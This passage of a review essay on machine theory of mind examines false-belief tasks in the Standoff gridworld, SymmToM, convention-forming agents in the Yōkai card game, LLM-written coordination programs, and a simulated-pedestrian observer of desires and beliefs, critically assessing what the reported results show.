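| Full, both | Every sequence, with and without a rival | Nothing |
| Single | One of the 18 kinds of trial | The other 17 |
| Contrast | Every sequence without a rival, plus one kind with a rival | The other eight kinds with a rival |
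| Homogeneous | Trials in which the rival is right, wrong or unaware about both treats alike, and their matches without a rival | Trials in which it knows more about one treat than the other |

The networks scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial they had trained on, which shows little more than that the task is learnable. With the largest training set, the network saw each trial about 27 times on average, and Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have memorised a separate rule for each situation.

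On unfamiliar kinds of trial, accuracy was generally near perfect when the best choice was the same treat as in training, and low otherwise. The contrast set with a fully informed rival is the closest to the animal procedure. In a version that Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed in 2007, the animal first gets used to choosing food alone, then meets a dominant rival that has seen everything, and finally faces ignorant or mistaken ones. Networks trained this way did poorly with ignorant and mistaken rivals. This would happen if they had learned to take the large treat when alone and the small one when a rival was present. That rule is right in every training trial but wrong in most trials where the rival doesn't know where the large treat is.

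Nothing in that training set shows that a wall in front of a rival changes what the rival does, so the network would have to guess, without the years of experience a chimpanzee has of who can see what. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the network can't learn about beliefs.

More surprisingly, most networks trained on only one kind of sequence without a rival did poorly on other sequences without a rival. These trials involve no beliefs, since the player only has to remember where the large treat went. Some errors on trials with a rival may therefore have come from losing track of the food.

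Training on one set of sequences without a rival did transfer well, including to trials in which a rival was wrong about the large treat. That set had more swaps than average, which may have taught the networks to follow the food better. The large treat is always the best choice in those trials, so the networks could have chosen correctly without considering the rival.

### The hardest false beliefs

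Every network struggled with rivals that were unaware of the large treat and wrong about the small one, unless it had trained on them. In 34.5% of these trials, the rival's mistake leads it to the large treat by accident, compared with 20% or less for every other kind of rival. A player that always took the large treat would be right in about 65% of them. To do better, it has to work out which box the rival thinks holds the small treat, not just that the rival is mistaken.

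Trials in which the two treats swap places and then swap back were also difficult, and even networks that had trained on every kind of rival did worst on them. The difficulty may lie partly in following the food, because trials in which the treats swap places also made up nine of the ten worst for networks that had never trained with a rival.

Networks trained on rivals with the same state of knowledge about both treats transferred better than networks trained on rivals that knew more about one treat than the other. The difference averaged 10.2 percentage points but varied widely between pairs of training and test sets. The networks didn't share the chimpanzees' apparent trouble with two pieces of food. If they had, one might expect the second kind of training to work better.

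### Replacing one part at a time

A single accuracy score can't separate poor memory for food from poor inference about beliefs, so Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda split the task into parts in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. Their program has two matching halves, one for the player and one for the rival. In each half, one part finds the treats in every frame, another determines when the wall blocks the view, a third turns this information into a belief about where the treats are, and a fourth chooses a box. A separate part detects whether there is a rival, and the player's decision also takes the rival's predicted choice into account.

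The program scores 100% when every part uses hand-written rules. The researchers could then replace any part with a small neural network and leave the rest correct. They wrote the rules as smooth mathematical functions so that errors in the program's final choice could be used to train the network, without examples of the correct output for the part it replaced.

The trials fell into four groups. The first had no rival, the second had a fully informed rival, the third had a rival that was simply ignorant, and the fourth contained all other trials, including every case of false belief. The first training set contained only the first group, and each later set added the next group. For every setting, 20 networks were trained, and the three that did best on validation trials of the kinds seen in training were kept.

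Parts that found the treats for the player did well on all four groups, even after narrow training. The part that determines when the rival can see did worst. When this part was trained without the last group, the program was only 40–52% accurate on that group. The rest of the program has the locations of both treats, so choosing between them at random would score about 50%.

The training data partly explain this failure. When every rival is fully informed, a part that always indicates a clear view never causes a mistake. Adding ignorant rivals provides evidence that the wall matters, but the part still learns only from the player's final choice, which many wrong outputs for individual moments don't change. Training may also have failed in a simpler way, since Michelson and colleagues report that one of the rival's perception parts, apparently this one, never fully learned the task even when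 trained on all four groups.

The part that modelled the rival's belief did much better. This small network was trained on ignorant rivals but no mistaken ones, and it still generalised to the group with false beliefs. However, hand-written rules gave it correct information about what the rival could see, and working that out was the larger obstacle.

A learned version of the part that represents the player's own beliefs reached only 88% on new trials, although the trials without a rival had contained the same patterns of moves. The results therefore aren't explained simply by other minds being harder to model than one's own.

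### Whether first-person experience helps

According to simulation theory, people understand others by using their own minds as models. Some evidence from infants fits this theory. Karg and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which infants tried on blindfolds that were either opaque or secretly see-through, then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards an object. Infants who had worn the opaque kind followed the adult's gaze less, apparently because they used their own experience to judge what the adult could see.

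Michelson and colleagues tested a computational version of the theory by using one learned network for both the player's half and the rival's half. In one version, the network learned from both halves. In another, it learned only from the player's own experience and was then applied to the rival. They compared both versions with using a separate network for each half.

For the parts that find treats and form beliefs, a network that learned from both halves generalised no better than separate networks. It did only slightly better for decisions and when all the parts were learned. No version generalised well to the group with false beliefs.

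One possible reason is that the player always sees everything, so it never lacks information itself. The researchers therefore hid random moments from the player during training, gradually raising the chance of hiding each moment to 50%. The player formed five beliefs from five different sets of gaps, and another part combined them. This helped shared networks find treats but did not consistently help the other parts.

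An infant who wears a blindfold learns that this object blocks sight, and can recognise it on someone else. The player's random gaps, by contrast, had no visible cause, so the player could learn from them how to form a belief from incomplete information, but not that a wall can cause such a gap. Letting the player sit behind the wall might work better. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) includes role reversal with the rival among its approaches, which could supply this experience.

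### Beliefs or rules about behaviour

Sceptics of the chimpanzee studies argue that a subordinate could succeed by following a rule about visible behaviour, such as "avoid food that a dominant has looked at", which psychologists call the "evil eye" hypothesis. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested this hypothesis with a game, which *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which contained food. Both had seen one piece hidden, but only the subject had seen the other. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, subjects avoided the piece that both knew about, which the competitor had probably taken. When the subject chose first, that piece was still there, so the subject had no reason to avoid it. An animal following the evil-eye rule would avoid it in both cases.

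A sceptic can always propose another rule. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that being able to invent an alternative explanation doesn't mean the data support it. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, add that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the proposed rule.

These replies are weaker when the subject is a neural network, because researchers have a complete record of its experience and can check whether a rule fits every training trial. The rule of taking the small treat whenever a rival is present fits the contrast set with informed rivals, and it predicts much of how the networks failed.

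A test that separates rules from beliefs needs trials with the same events but different beliefs. The trials in which the treats swap places twice can be used for this. For example, the rival could see both treats go into their boxes, with only the timing of the wall changing between trials.

| Exchange the rival misses | What it ends up believing | The player's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The first | Right about both treats, because it saw the second exchange | Small treat |
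| The second | Wrong about both treats | Large treat |
| Both | Right about both treats, by luck | Small treat |

The rule "take the large treat if the wall ever blocked the rival's view" works only in the second row. Counting how often the wall closed doesn't help either, because the first two rows have the same count but different answers. The trial in which a mistaken rival happens to reach the large treat detects networks that use a different rule, "take whichever treat the rival never saw". These trials are informative only if they are left out of training and the network gets the same sequence right when no rival is present. Without that second check, a network that fails may have lost track of the food.

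A network could still pass every one of these tests by storing where each treat was when the rival last had a clear view of it. The hand-written belief part does roughly this, and it predicts this rival as well as attributing a belief would. The network would still need to detect when the rival can see, but in Standoff the only sign of a blocked view is an opaque wall in a fixed position. A network could treat that wall as an arbitrary signal, much as ToMnet could have relied on distance. Turning the rival around or making the wall transparent would show whether the network had learned anything about sight. Chimpanzees have already passed a version of the transparent-wall test. In the 2000 experiments, subordinates behaved as if they knew that a dominant could see through a transparent barrier.

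## SymmToM and Yōkai: agents that learn by acting together

ToMnet only predicted what an actor would do next. In SymmToM, a grid world, and Yōkai, a cooperative card game, every agent also has to act. Its actions change what the others do, and researchers score it on the reward it earns. A high reward doesn't necessarily show that an agent worked out what the others know, because agents that train together can settle on a private code instead.

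### How a fixed partner makes inference unnecessary

When several agents learn by reinforcement learning at once, each must keep adapting as the others' policies change. Researchers usually train them by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a guessing game to illustrate the problem. Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees the action and guesses the number. A correct guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. Either player can sit out a round for zero points, and Bob sees the true number after every round. No action is tied to a particular number in advance, so each pair that trains together develops its own code.

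Over 16 rounds, a Bob that relies on its code earns 16 points with the Alice it trained with. With an unfamiliar Alice that uses a random code, it guesses right about a quarter of the time and loses about eight points. A more careful Bob could skip guessing the first time it sees each action, record the number, and guess from then on, which would earn about 12 points with any Alice. Training with one fixed partner still favours the Bob that infers nothing, because it earns four more points with that partner.

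Pairing agents that have never practised together is a test of zero-shot coordination. If A and B are two separately trained pairs, their cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ × [score of A's first player with B's second + score of B's first player with A's second]

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure, the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap means the agents rely on conventions that unfamiliar partners don't share.

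### SymmToM: seeing a conversation without hearing it

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) wanted a setting in which every agent takes part and has the same abilities. In SymmToM, three or four agents share a square grid and try to collect pieces of information. Each agent starts with some of the pieces, and everyone knows who started with what. On every turn, an agent can move one cell and say one piece that it knows. It sees the whole grid but hears only agents in the cells around it.

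An agent earns reward by learning new pieces of information and by telling others pieces they lack. Once it has the full set, it can step on its own recharge base for a large bonus, but it then forgets everything it learned from others. The other agents need to notice this, because an agent that knew everything may now be worth talking to again.

Suppose the red agent sees the blue and green agents next to each other on the far side of the grid. They may have exchanged information, but red can't hear what they said. Whether red should walk over to green depends on what blue has probably said.

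The basic learning method, MADDPG, gives each agent's training signal access to everyone's observations and actions, but each agent plays using only its own. It has no memory. Sclar and colleagues compared it with a version that has a recurrent memory and with three versions that keep a table of who knows what. The table adds whatever an agent has just heard and erases borrowed knowledge after a recharge. The three versions differ in how they treat conversations out of earshot:

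- The conservative version assumes that nothing was said.
- The greedy version assumes that each speaker chose the piece that the fewest listeners knew.
- The estimating version learns a probability for each piece.

An "oracle" agent received the true table. The researchers also wrote a simple routine by hand, in which agents go to the centre, recite everything they know in turn until they have the full set, recharge and come back.

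The learning agents trained for 60,000 episodes, with nine runs for each setting. The table shows the average reward per agent for four agents on a 6 × 6 grid.

| Agents | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 22 | 13 |
| Recurrent memory | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Conservative table | 40 | 31 | 25 |
| Greedy table | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| Estimating table | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Oracle | 70 | 47 | 32 |
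| Hand-written routine | 60 | 74 | 74 |

Across all 12 combinations of grid size, number of agents and number of pieces, the best table version earned 42% more on average than the recurrent agent, so keeping track of others' knowledge helped. With four pieces, the oracle earned a reward of 70 while the best table version earned 40, which suggests that better tracking would help much more.

With 12 pieces, however, the oracle earned only 32, while the hand-written routine earned 74. Most of the shortfall must have had a cause other than missing knowledge about minds, such as poor movement or poor choices about what to say. In one setting (three agents, a 12 × 12 grid and six pieces), the greedy agents beat the oracle by 61 to 40.

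The routine also shows that agents can earn a high reward with little theory of mind. Its agents never model what the others know. They meet in the centre because the programmer programmed them all to follow that convention.

Sclar and colleagues therefore built test scenes in which they controlled some of the agents. In one, the red agent should walk to the right only if it assumes that two agents on the left, out of earshot, have shared what they know. The greedy version has this assumption built in, yet on the small grid it chose correctly in 25% of trials and wrongly in 58%. On a test of second-order reasoning (what one agent thinks another thinks), success rates were between 69% and 76%, but the agents without memory scored 74%, so passing is weak evidence of reasoning about nested beliefs.

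All the SymmToM agents trained and played with the same partners. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that such agents can give private meanings to movements or messages, though they saw no clear sign of it.

### The card game Yōkai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) turns a cooperative card game into a test of belief tracking and pairs agents with unfamiliar partners. Most experiments use two players and nine face-down cards in three colours. The players win if each colour ends up in one connected group.

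On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one of them and then either reveals a hint card or places a revealed one. Every card must stay connected to the rest. A hint shows one or more colours and goes on top of a card, which nobody can then move or look at again. Hints can be ambiguous or wrong. Players see which cards their partner looks at, but not the colours.

Players can also end the game at the start of a turn instead of looking at cards. If they have won, their score is

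5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (revealed hints not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

With four hints, a pair scores 4 if it uses all of them correctly, but would score 20 if it ended a winning game before revealing any. If the pair stops early on a losing board, it loses. A good player stops once it has enough evidence about the cards, including those it has never looked at.

Much of that evidence comes from the partner's moves. Suppose a player remembers that card 1 is blue. The partner looks at cards 1 and 2, then moves card 1 next to card 2. If the partner is grouping colours, card 2 is probably blue too. Both players can now treat this as shared knowledge, provided the first player keeps track of the cards as they move.

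This inference depends on the partner's purpose. The same move could mean "the card on the left is red" in a private code, and a partner trained on that code would read it correctly without considering anyone's beliefs.

### Scores with training partners and with strangers

The 2025 agents trained for a billion steps and still played badly. With an aid that kept every card they had seen visible, the best design won 71.8% of games. Without it, a transformer with an explicit memory won 43.5%. ToMTrack, which added a training task of predicting every card's colour and a separate input for the last action, raised this to 48.3%. None of these three designs ended games early. Five people who played 25 games between them won 95% and successfully ended 65% early.

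When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the success rate of the memory-aided design and ToMTrack fell by 88.5% on average.

A revised study, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, used a different training set-up, and agents learned to stop early. They again trained for a billion steps, with 12 runs per method, each taking six to 12 hours. The baseline was IPPO, in which each agent learns independently with a standard algorithm called PPO. The researchers compared it with three methods meant to discourage private codes:

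- High-entropy training rewards agents for keeping their choices varied.
- Other-Play shows each agent its own randomly recoloured and rotated view of the board, so partners can't rely on a rule such as "blue goes at the top".
- Off-belief learning trains a series of policies, each of which interprets past moves as if the previous policy had made them.

The table gives results for two players with nine cards and the memory aid.

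| Method | Score, training partner | Score, unseen partner | Early stops that won, training partner (%) | Early stops that won, unseen partner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92 | 50 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99 | 69 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93 | 83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89 | 78 |

IPPO agents beat the human average of 5.7 with their own partners, but lost most of their score with strangers. They ended games early less often with strangers, and were wrong half the time when they did. Human players won every game they ended early. The human average is only a rough guide because it comes from 25 games, but people had to remember the cards without the agents' memory aid. Without that aid, Other-Play agents scored 0.0, or 0.3 with a transformer memory.

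Adding players lowered scores. With three players, IPPO scored 7.8 with training partners and 0.2 with strangers. With four, no method reached 1 with either kind of partner, and with the full 16 cards IPPO failed even in self-play. Agents that fail in self-play can't be tested for reliance on conventions, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues recommend the nine-card game with the memory aid for tests of coordination.

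The "unseen" partners here came from the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this made the test too easy. They trained 176 Other-Play agents using 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so Other-Play agents in Yōkai played about as well with partners from a new implementation as with partners from a new training run. They did not test other methods, or partners trained by a different method.

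### Separating belief from convention

The agents had a memory aid, so forgetting cards can't explain the drop in the table. They also did well in self-play, so they were able to learn the game. The drop with strangers must therefore come from how partners interpret each other.

When Ruhdorfer and colleagues used Other-Play to randomise only the colours, agents scored 7.6 with training partners and 2.1 with strangers. Randomising only the board's rotation gave 6.4 and 4.8, almost the same as randomising both. The most damaging private codes therefore seem to have concerned places and directions more than colours. In Hanabi, the card game used in most earlier studies, randomising colours had been enough to prevent most private codes.

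Agents that are kept from developing a private code don't necessarily learn to infer their partner's intentions instead. The 2025 study tested this in a position where a player who understood the partner's last move could complete the blue group. A player relying on memory alone would see no difference between moving a blue card and moving a red one. The researchers ranked all possible moves by the probability that Other-Play agents gave them, with 1 the most likely. The move that required the inference had an average rank of 87 for the memory-aided agents and 99 for ToMTrack. Both ranked it below moves that put different colours together, which ranked around 30. These agents had lost much of their private code but hadn't learned to interpret their partner's moves, at least in this position.

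The researchers also looked for beliefs inside the networks by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each card's colour from a network's internal activity. In 2025, the probes' accuracy was good through the early and middle parts of a game, then fell as more cards moved. In 2026, the probes did better than chance with training partners but less well with strangers, and worse than a program that remembered every card it had been able to see.

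This suggests that the agents' beliefs deteriorate over long games and with unfamiliar partners. However, the 2026 probes were trained on games with training partners, so some of the drop with unfamiliar partners may have occurred because the network stored the same information in a different form. A successful probe also can't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds.

### Recognising the kind of partner

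If no single policy suits every partner, an agent can prepare several and choose among them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* does this in Overcooked, where two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup. Its method, TBS, trains ten pairs of cooks with different reward preferences, then groups the pairs by how well their members work together after swapping partners. The similarity of pairs A and B is the sum of their two cross-play scores divided by the sum of their two self-play scores.

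TBS trains a specialist partner for each group of cooks. It also trains one network per group to predict what that group's cooks intend to do next, and a general network that does this for all cooks. During a game, it selects the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's.

When tested with ten held-out partners, TBS matched or beat a single policy trained on the whole pool in six of seven kitchens when agents saw everything, and in all seven when they saw only part of the kitchen. On the hardest kitchen, its advantage widened as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners. The single policy tended to learn safe behaviour that was acceptable to every partner but ideal for few of them.

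It is less clear that inferring intentions produced the gain. The usual version predicts 44 intentions, but a version that predicted only the six basic actions scored almost as well, so recognising a familiar style of play may be enough. The held-out partners also came from the same training process as the pool, so TBS has the same limitation as ToMnet, whose new actors came from a familiar population.

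In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study partners that walk out of view. Their agent, PIP, estimates where the hidden partner is, what it will do next and what it will do later. Training uses the partner's recorded positions and actions as labels, but during play PIP has only its own observations. With 12 held-out partners, PIP scored 249.0 on an open layout, against 165.5 for the next best method, and 125.8 against 77.3 on a ring-shaped one. On another layout the scores were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The full method also generates more varied training partners, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the estimates.

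*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop so that an agent can plan ahead. The model learns to infer the agent's goals and beliefs from the agent's own actions, then applies the same inference to its teammates. Michelson and colleagues had tried a similar idea in Standoff, but it helped little.

The researchers tested MetaMind in battles from the video game StarCraft by replacing one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run. Its median win rate averaged 62.7% across eight maps, compared with 25.9% for MARIE, a world model that relies on shared information during training. MetaMind first adjusted its inference using a few games, so this was not a zero-shot test. The two systems differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this result how much the self-knowledge contributed.

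A single MetaMind model also learned to play 13 maps with teams of different sizes. Its normalised win rate rose from 0.21 to 0.55 as the network grew from one million to 200 million weights. But it had trained on all 13 maps, so these results aren't evidence that it can handle a new group size. It had to observe about 12 steps on average to identify a goal, while models trained on one map had to observe about five.

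Some tasks may not need such methods. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that in HeMAC, an environment for teams of agents with different abilities, plain IPPO worked with new teammates about as well as a more complex scheme designed for that purpose. If the task largely determines what each agent should do, agents have less opportunity to develop private codes.

### Programs written by language models

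The largest gain on Yōkai came from a different approach. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to write a program that plays the game. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise its program. The model could test the program only in self-play, but was told to make it play well with independently written partners. Each run started from scratch, with differently worded instructions and no access to programs from other runs.

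| Version of Yōkai | Best earlier method, unseen partner | GPT-6 Astra, unseen partner | Claude Fable 5.1, unseen partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cards, memory aid | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Nine cards, no memory aid | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 16 cards, memory aid | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Without the memory aid, both models' programs scored above the human average of 5.7. Their scores with strangers were close to their self-play scores. Programs by the two models also worked well together, so the results don't depend on both partners coming from the same model. Less capable models did much worse. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 2.0 on the easiest version and 0.4 with 16 cards.

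Two layouts in a harder version of Overcooked require partners to establish a convention while they play. With unseen partners, the best earlier methods scored 7 and 23 on these layouts, and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 172 and 218. Chirra and colleagues found code in the programs that models the partner's behaviour, signals an intended convention and switches to another if the partner departs from it, as the careful Bob does in the guessing game.

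The instructions also mattered. When the researchers told models to maximise self-play performance in Overcooked, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger performance gap between training partners and strangers. A strong model can evidently write either a policy that relies on private conventions or one that works with strangers, depending on which it is told to optimise.

Unlike separately trained networks, the models in independent runs have been trained on much of the same text, and may follow the same conventions as a result. These shared expectations about sensible play could account for some of the success. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard Overcooked layouts, and programs also coordinated well on two new layouts.

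Results from Hanabi suggest how much it helps to know a partner's conventions. Chirra and colleagues paired programs with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 without a description of those conventions and 20.3 with one, close to the bot's score of 21.1 when paired with itself. The networks trained with standard methods scored at most 5.6.

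## Simulated pedestrians: new people and new false beliefs

The Yōkai networks had no separate place to store beliefs, so the researchers had to probe the networks for signs of them. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built an observer that estimates an actor's desires and beliefs, then uses those estimates to predict where the actor is going. They tested it on simulated pedestrians, including people and false beliefs absent from training. The observer predicted destinations about as well for new people as for familiar ones, but its estimates of their false beliefs were poor.

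### How the pedestrians choose a destination

The pedestrians walk through a street-like network with 24 destinations, four in each of six categories (classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home). Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among the categories and among the places in each category, and a fixed belief about whether each place is open. Every place is actually open, so the only false belief a pedestrian can have is that a place is closed.

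For each trip, the simulator draws a category according to the actor's preferences, rules out the places that the actor believes are closed, and draws a destination from the rest. Suppose an actor that wants food chooses among the four food places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If it believes the first is closed, the probabilities for the other three become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The actor then takes one of the shortest routes, with shorter ones more likely.

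These false beliefs are simpler than Sally's because they never change, but they are harder to detect because nothing the actor sees causes them. A Standoff player can work out what its rival believes from what the rival has seen, but here the observer can only notice which places an actor visits and which it seems to avoid.

The group's earlier model, *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), has three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions. In tests on 100 simulated walkers on a campus map with 3,185 points, it predicted destinations much better than ToMnet did. But it was trained without labels for mental states, and nothing else in its training tied the layers to the states they were named after. The walkers had different preferences but no false beliefs, so the "belief" layer had none to represent.

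### Three inputs and a bottleneck

The new observer receives three sets of walks by the same actor, as lists of coordinates:

- ten earlier trips chosen at random, which show what the actor usually likes
- five recent trips, which may show a change
- the part of the current trip that the actor has completed so far

A separate transformer summarises each set of trips in 64 numbers. The network uses the ten earlier trips to estimate how strongly the actor prefers each of the 24 places, and uses the earlier and recent trips together to estimate the probability that the actor believes each place is open. For example, if someone often went to a café but hasn't been there lately, they may think it has closed.

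The final part of the network predicts the destination from the 24 desire estimates, the 24 belief estimates and the summary of the current walk. It never receives the summaries of the other trips, so everything the network has learned about the actor's past must pass through the bottleneck of those 48 numbers.

The simulator supplies the correct destination, preferences and beliefs during training, but the network receives only the walks at test time. Because most places are open, an error about a place the actor believes is closed counts five times as much in training as an error about an open one.

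Doering and colleagues compared this network with several others. The most important is a matched network that has the same inputs and training labels and predicts the destination directly from the three summaries. They also used a Bayesian inverse-planning model that has no variable for beliefs. Its prior comes from how often the actor visited each place on the ten earlier trips, and its likelihood assumes that actors take near-shortest routes, as they do in the simulator.

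### New actors and new belief patterns

The training set has 2,040 trips by 15 actors under eight belief patterns. In one pattern the actor has no false beliefs, and in the other seven it wrongly believes that three to five places are closed. In one of these seven, the actor believes that three of the four food places are closed. There are four test sets of 480 trips each, one for each combination of familiar or new actors with familiar or new belief patterns.

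The simulator drew the new actors' preferences separately from those of the training actors. In the first of two new belief patterns, actors believed that two study places and three exercise places were closed. Each of these places was believed closed in some training pattern, but never in this combination. In the second, actors believed that three food places and two social places were closed, including two that were not believed closed in any training pattern.

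The table shows the percentage of times each model's first choice of destination was right. Guessing would score about 4%. The networks' scores are averages over three training runs.

| Test trips | Bottleneck, half the path | Matched network, half the path | Bayesian model, half the path | Bottleneck, full path | Matched network, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, familiar beliefs | 36.3 | 31.5 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
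| New actors, familiar beliefs | 36.1 | 27.5 | 40.4 | 56.9 | 42.8 |
| Familiar actors, new beliefs | 34.4 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 51.9 | 43.6 |
| New actors, new beliefs | 38.0 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 55.9 | 44.9 |

The bottleneck network did about as well with new actors as with familiar ones, and its score fell by at most about four points with new beliefs. However, the new actors were similar to the familiar ones, since they chose among the same 24 places and picked routes in the same way.

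The results for new beliefs are even less informative, because a model can keep its accuracy on new false beliefs without inferring any beliefs. Doering and colleagues also trained a network that received only the current walk, so it had no record of which places an actor had been avoiding. Given half the path, it scored 28.0% with familiar actors and beliefs and 27.5% when both were new. The Bayesian model, which ignores beliefs, lost less than one point when the belief patterns changed.

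The largest gap in the study is between the bottleneck network and the Bayesian model when both are given the full path. With new actors and new beliefs, the network scored 55.9% and the Bayesian model 94.2%. But by then the actor has arrived, so the task barely tests inference about its mind. The network does badly because it averages over every step of the walk, which dilutes the information about where the actor arrived. With familiar beliefs, its accuracy fell by about three points over the last tenth of the path. At 90% of the path, the Bayesian model led by only 9 to 11 points.

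The bottleneck network beat the matched network in every row, by 5 to 14 points, but this advantage may not be reliable. In a further comparison with five training runs per network, the matched network averaged 25.3% and the bottleneck network 19.6%, and the bottleneck network's scores varied much more from run to run. Doering and colleagues don't report how much of the path the networks received in this comparison. They see the bottleneck's main advantage as letting researchers change a belief or desire estimate and see what happens to the prediction, and they don't claim that it makes predictions more accurate in general.

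### Editing a desire or a belief

In the desire test, the researchers replaced the network's estimate of an actor's preferences with one for a different category. For example, they took an actor on its way to class and entered equal preferences for the four food places and none for anything else. They did not change the belief estimates or the half-finished walk.

The predictions moved in the right direction. With these hand-made preferences, the probability of the new category rose by an average of 34 percentage points for familiar actors. With less extreme preferences, averaged from the network's own estimates, the rise was 13.5 points for new actors. Depending on the test, the effect was statistically significant for 27 to 30 of the 30 possible switches between categories.

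The belief test, which used only trips to one of the actor's three favourite places, changed the estimate for the actor's real destination to "closed" and the estimates for the other three places in its category to "open". In the simulator, actors never go to a place they believe is closed, so the network's probability for that destination should drop to zero. It dropped by 1.5 percentage points for familiar actors and 2.4 for new ones. In a separate check on half-finished walks, the network gave the actor's destination an average probability of about 8%, so drops of this size probably left most of it in place.

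The direction of the effect is reasonably secure for new actors. For familiar actors, the effect was no longer quite significant (p = .052) once the researchers averaged each actor's results to account for the dependence between trips by the same person. The other three places in the category together gained only about 0.6 points.

A harder test compared the edited network with the simulator. The researchers gave a simulated actor the same edited belief or desire, let it choose a new destination, and checked whether the network now predicted that destination. The network's top prediction matched the actor's choice in 8% to 10% of cases, and its top five included that choice in 33% to 37%. Random guesses would match about 4% and 21% of the time. In this test, closing the original destination raised its predicted probability very slightly instead of lowering it. When the researchers trained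 the network on actors with many more false beliefs, the desire edits worked better, with the top prediction matching in 18% and 22% of cases. The belief edits still matched in only 6% to 8%.

Edits like these can also give a network combinations of inputs that were absent from its training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied this problem in image classifiers that identify birds from named features, such as wing colour, plus an unlabelled side channel. They corrected the classifiers' estimates of these features one at a time and left the side channel unchanged. Even when the classifiers had been trained to predict well with every feature correct, predictions became worse than with no corrections at some point in 91% of the sampled sequences of corrections.

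The pedestrian network has a similar side channel, the summary of the current walk. An obvious check is whether the network predicts destinations better when given the actor's true beliefs instead of its own estimates of them. Doering and colleagues ran the network this way but don't report its accuracy.

### How much the network learned about beliefs

On trips with familiar belief patterns, the network's belief estimates were right for 76.1% of places, which is worse than the roughly 86% it would get by marking every place "open" for every actor. The F1 score for places that actors believe are closed is a more useful measure, because it is high only if the network finds most of these places and rarely marks others by mistake. The network's score was 33.3%.

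Doering and colleagues argue that this reflects real detection of false beliefs, because marking everything "open" would score zero. But there is a much better simple rule. Nine of the 24 places are closed in at least two of the eight training patterns. Suppose an observer marks these nine as closed for every actor without looking at a single walk. Across the eight patterns it makes 72 marks, of which 20 are right, and there are 26 closed places to find. Its score is

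F1 = (2 × 20) / (72 + 26) ≈ 41%

This assumes that the patterns are equally common and that the score pools all the places together. We would also expect this rule from a network that had learned only how often each place is closed. Because training counts errors about closed places five times as heavily as errors about open ones, such a network does best by marking as closed any place that is closed more than one-sixth of the time. The nine places are closed at least a quarter of the time, and the others at most an eighth.

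The network's F1 score peaked at 40.4% early in training, almost exactly what this rule would give, then fell to 33.3%. The network may have learned mainly which places tend to be closed and little about what each actor believes. It did learn something about individuals, though, since in most of the groups of actors and places that the researchers compared, it gave a place a higher probability of being closed when the actor believed it was.

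Two further results suggest that the belief estimates hardly affect the predicted destination. Setting every belief to "open" changed the predictions slightly, and shuffling the estimates changed them about a tenth as much. If the shuffle swapped estimates between trips, as seems likely, one actor's estimates worked almost as well as another's. A version trained without the recent trips or belief estimates had accuracy within about one point of the full network's, and sometimes higher. Removing the desire estimates, however, lowered accuracy substantially.

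Good goal prediction is therefore poor evidence of belief inference. An observer can usually predict where someone is going from their preferences and their route, and a false belief about a few places rarely changes the prediction. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports a similar gap for other simulated agents. Its models identified the agents' goals with 98% to 100% accuracy but their "belief systems" with at most 34%. The parallel is loose because a belief system there means a moral outlook, such as "lawful neutral", rather than a belief about the world.

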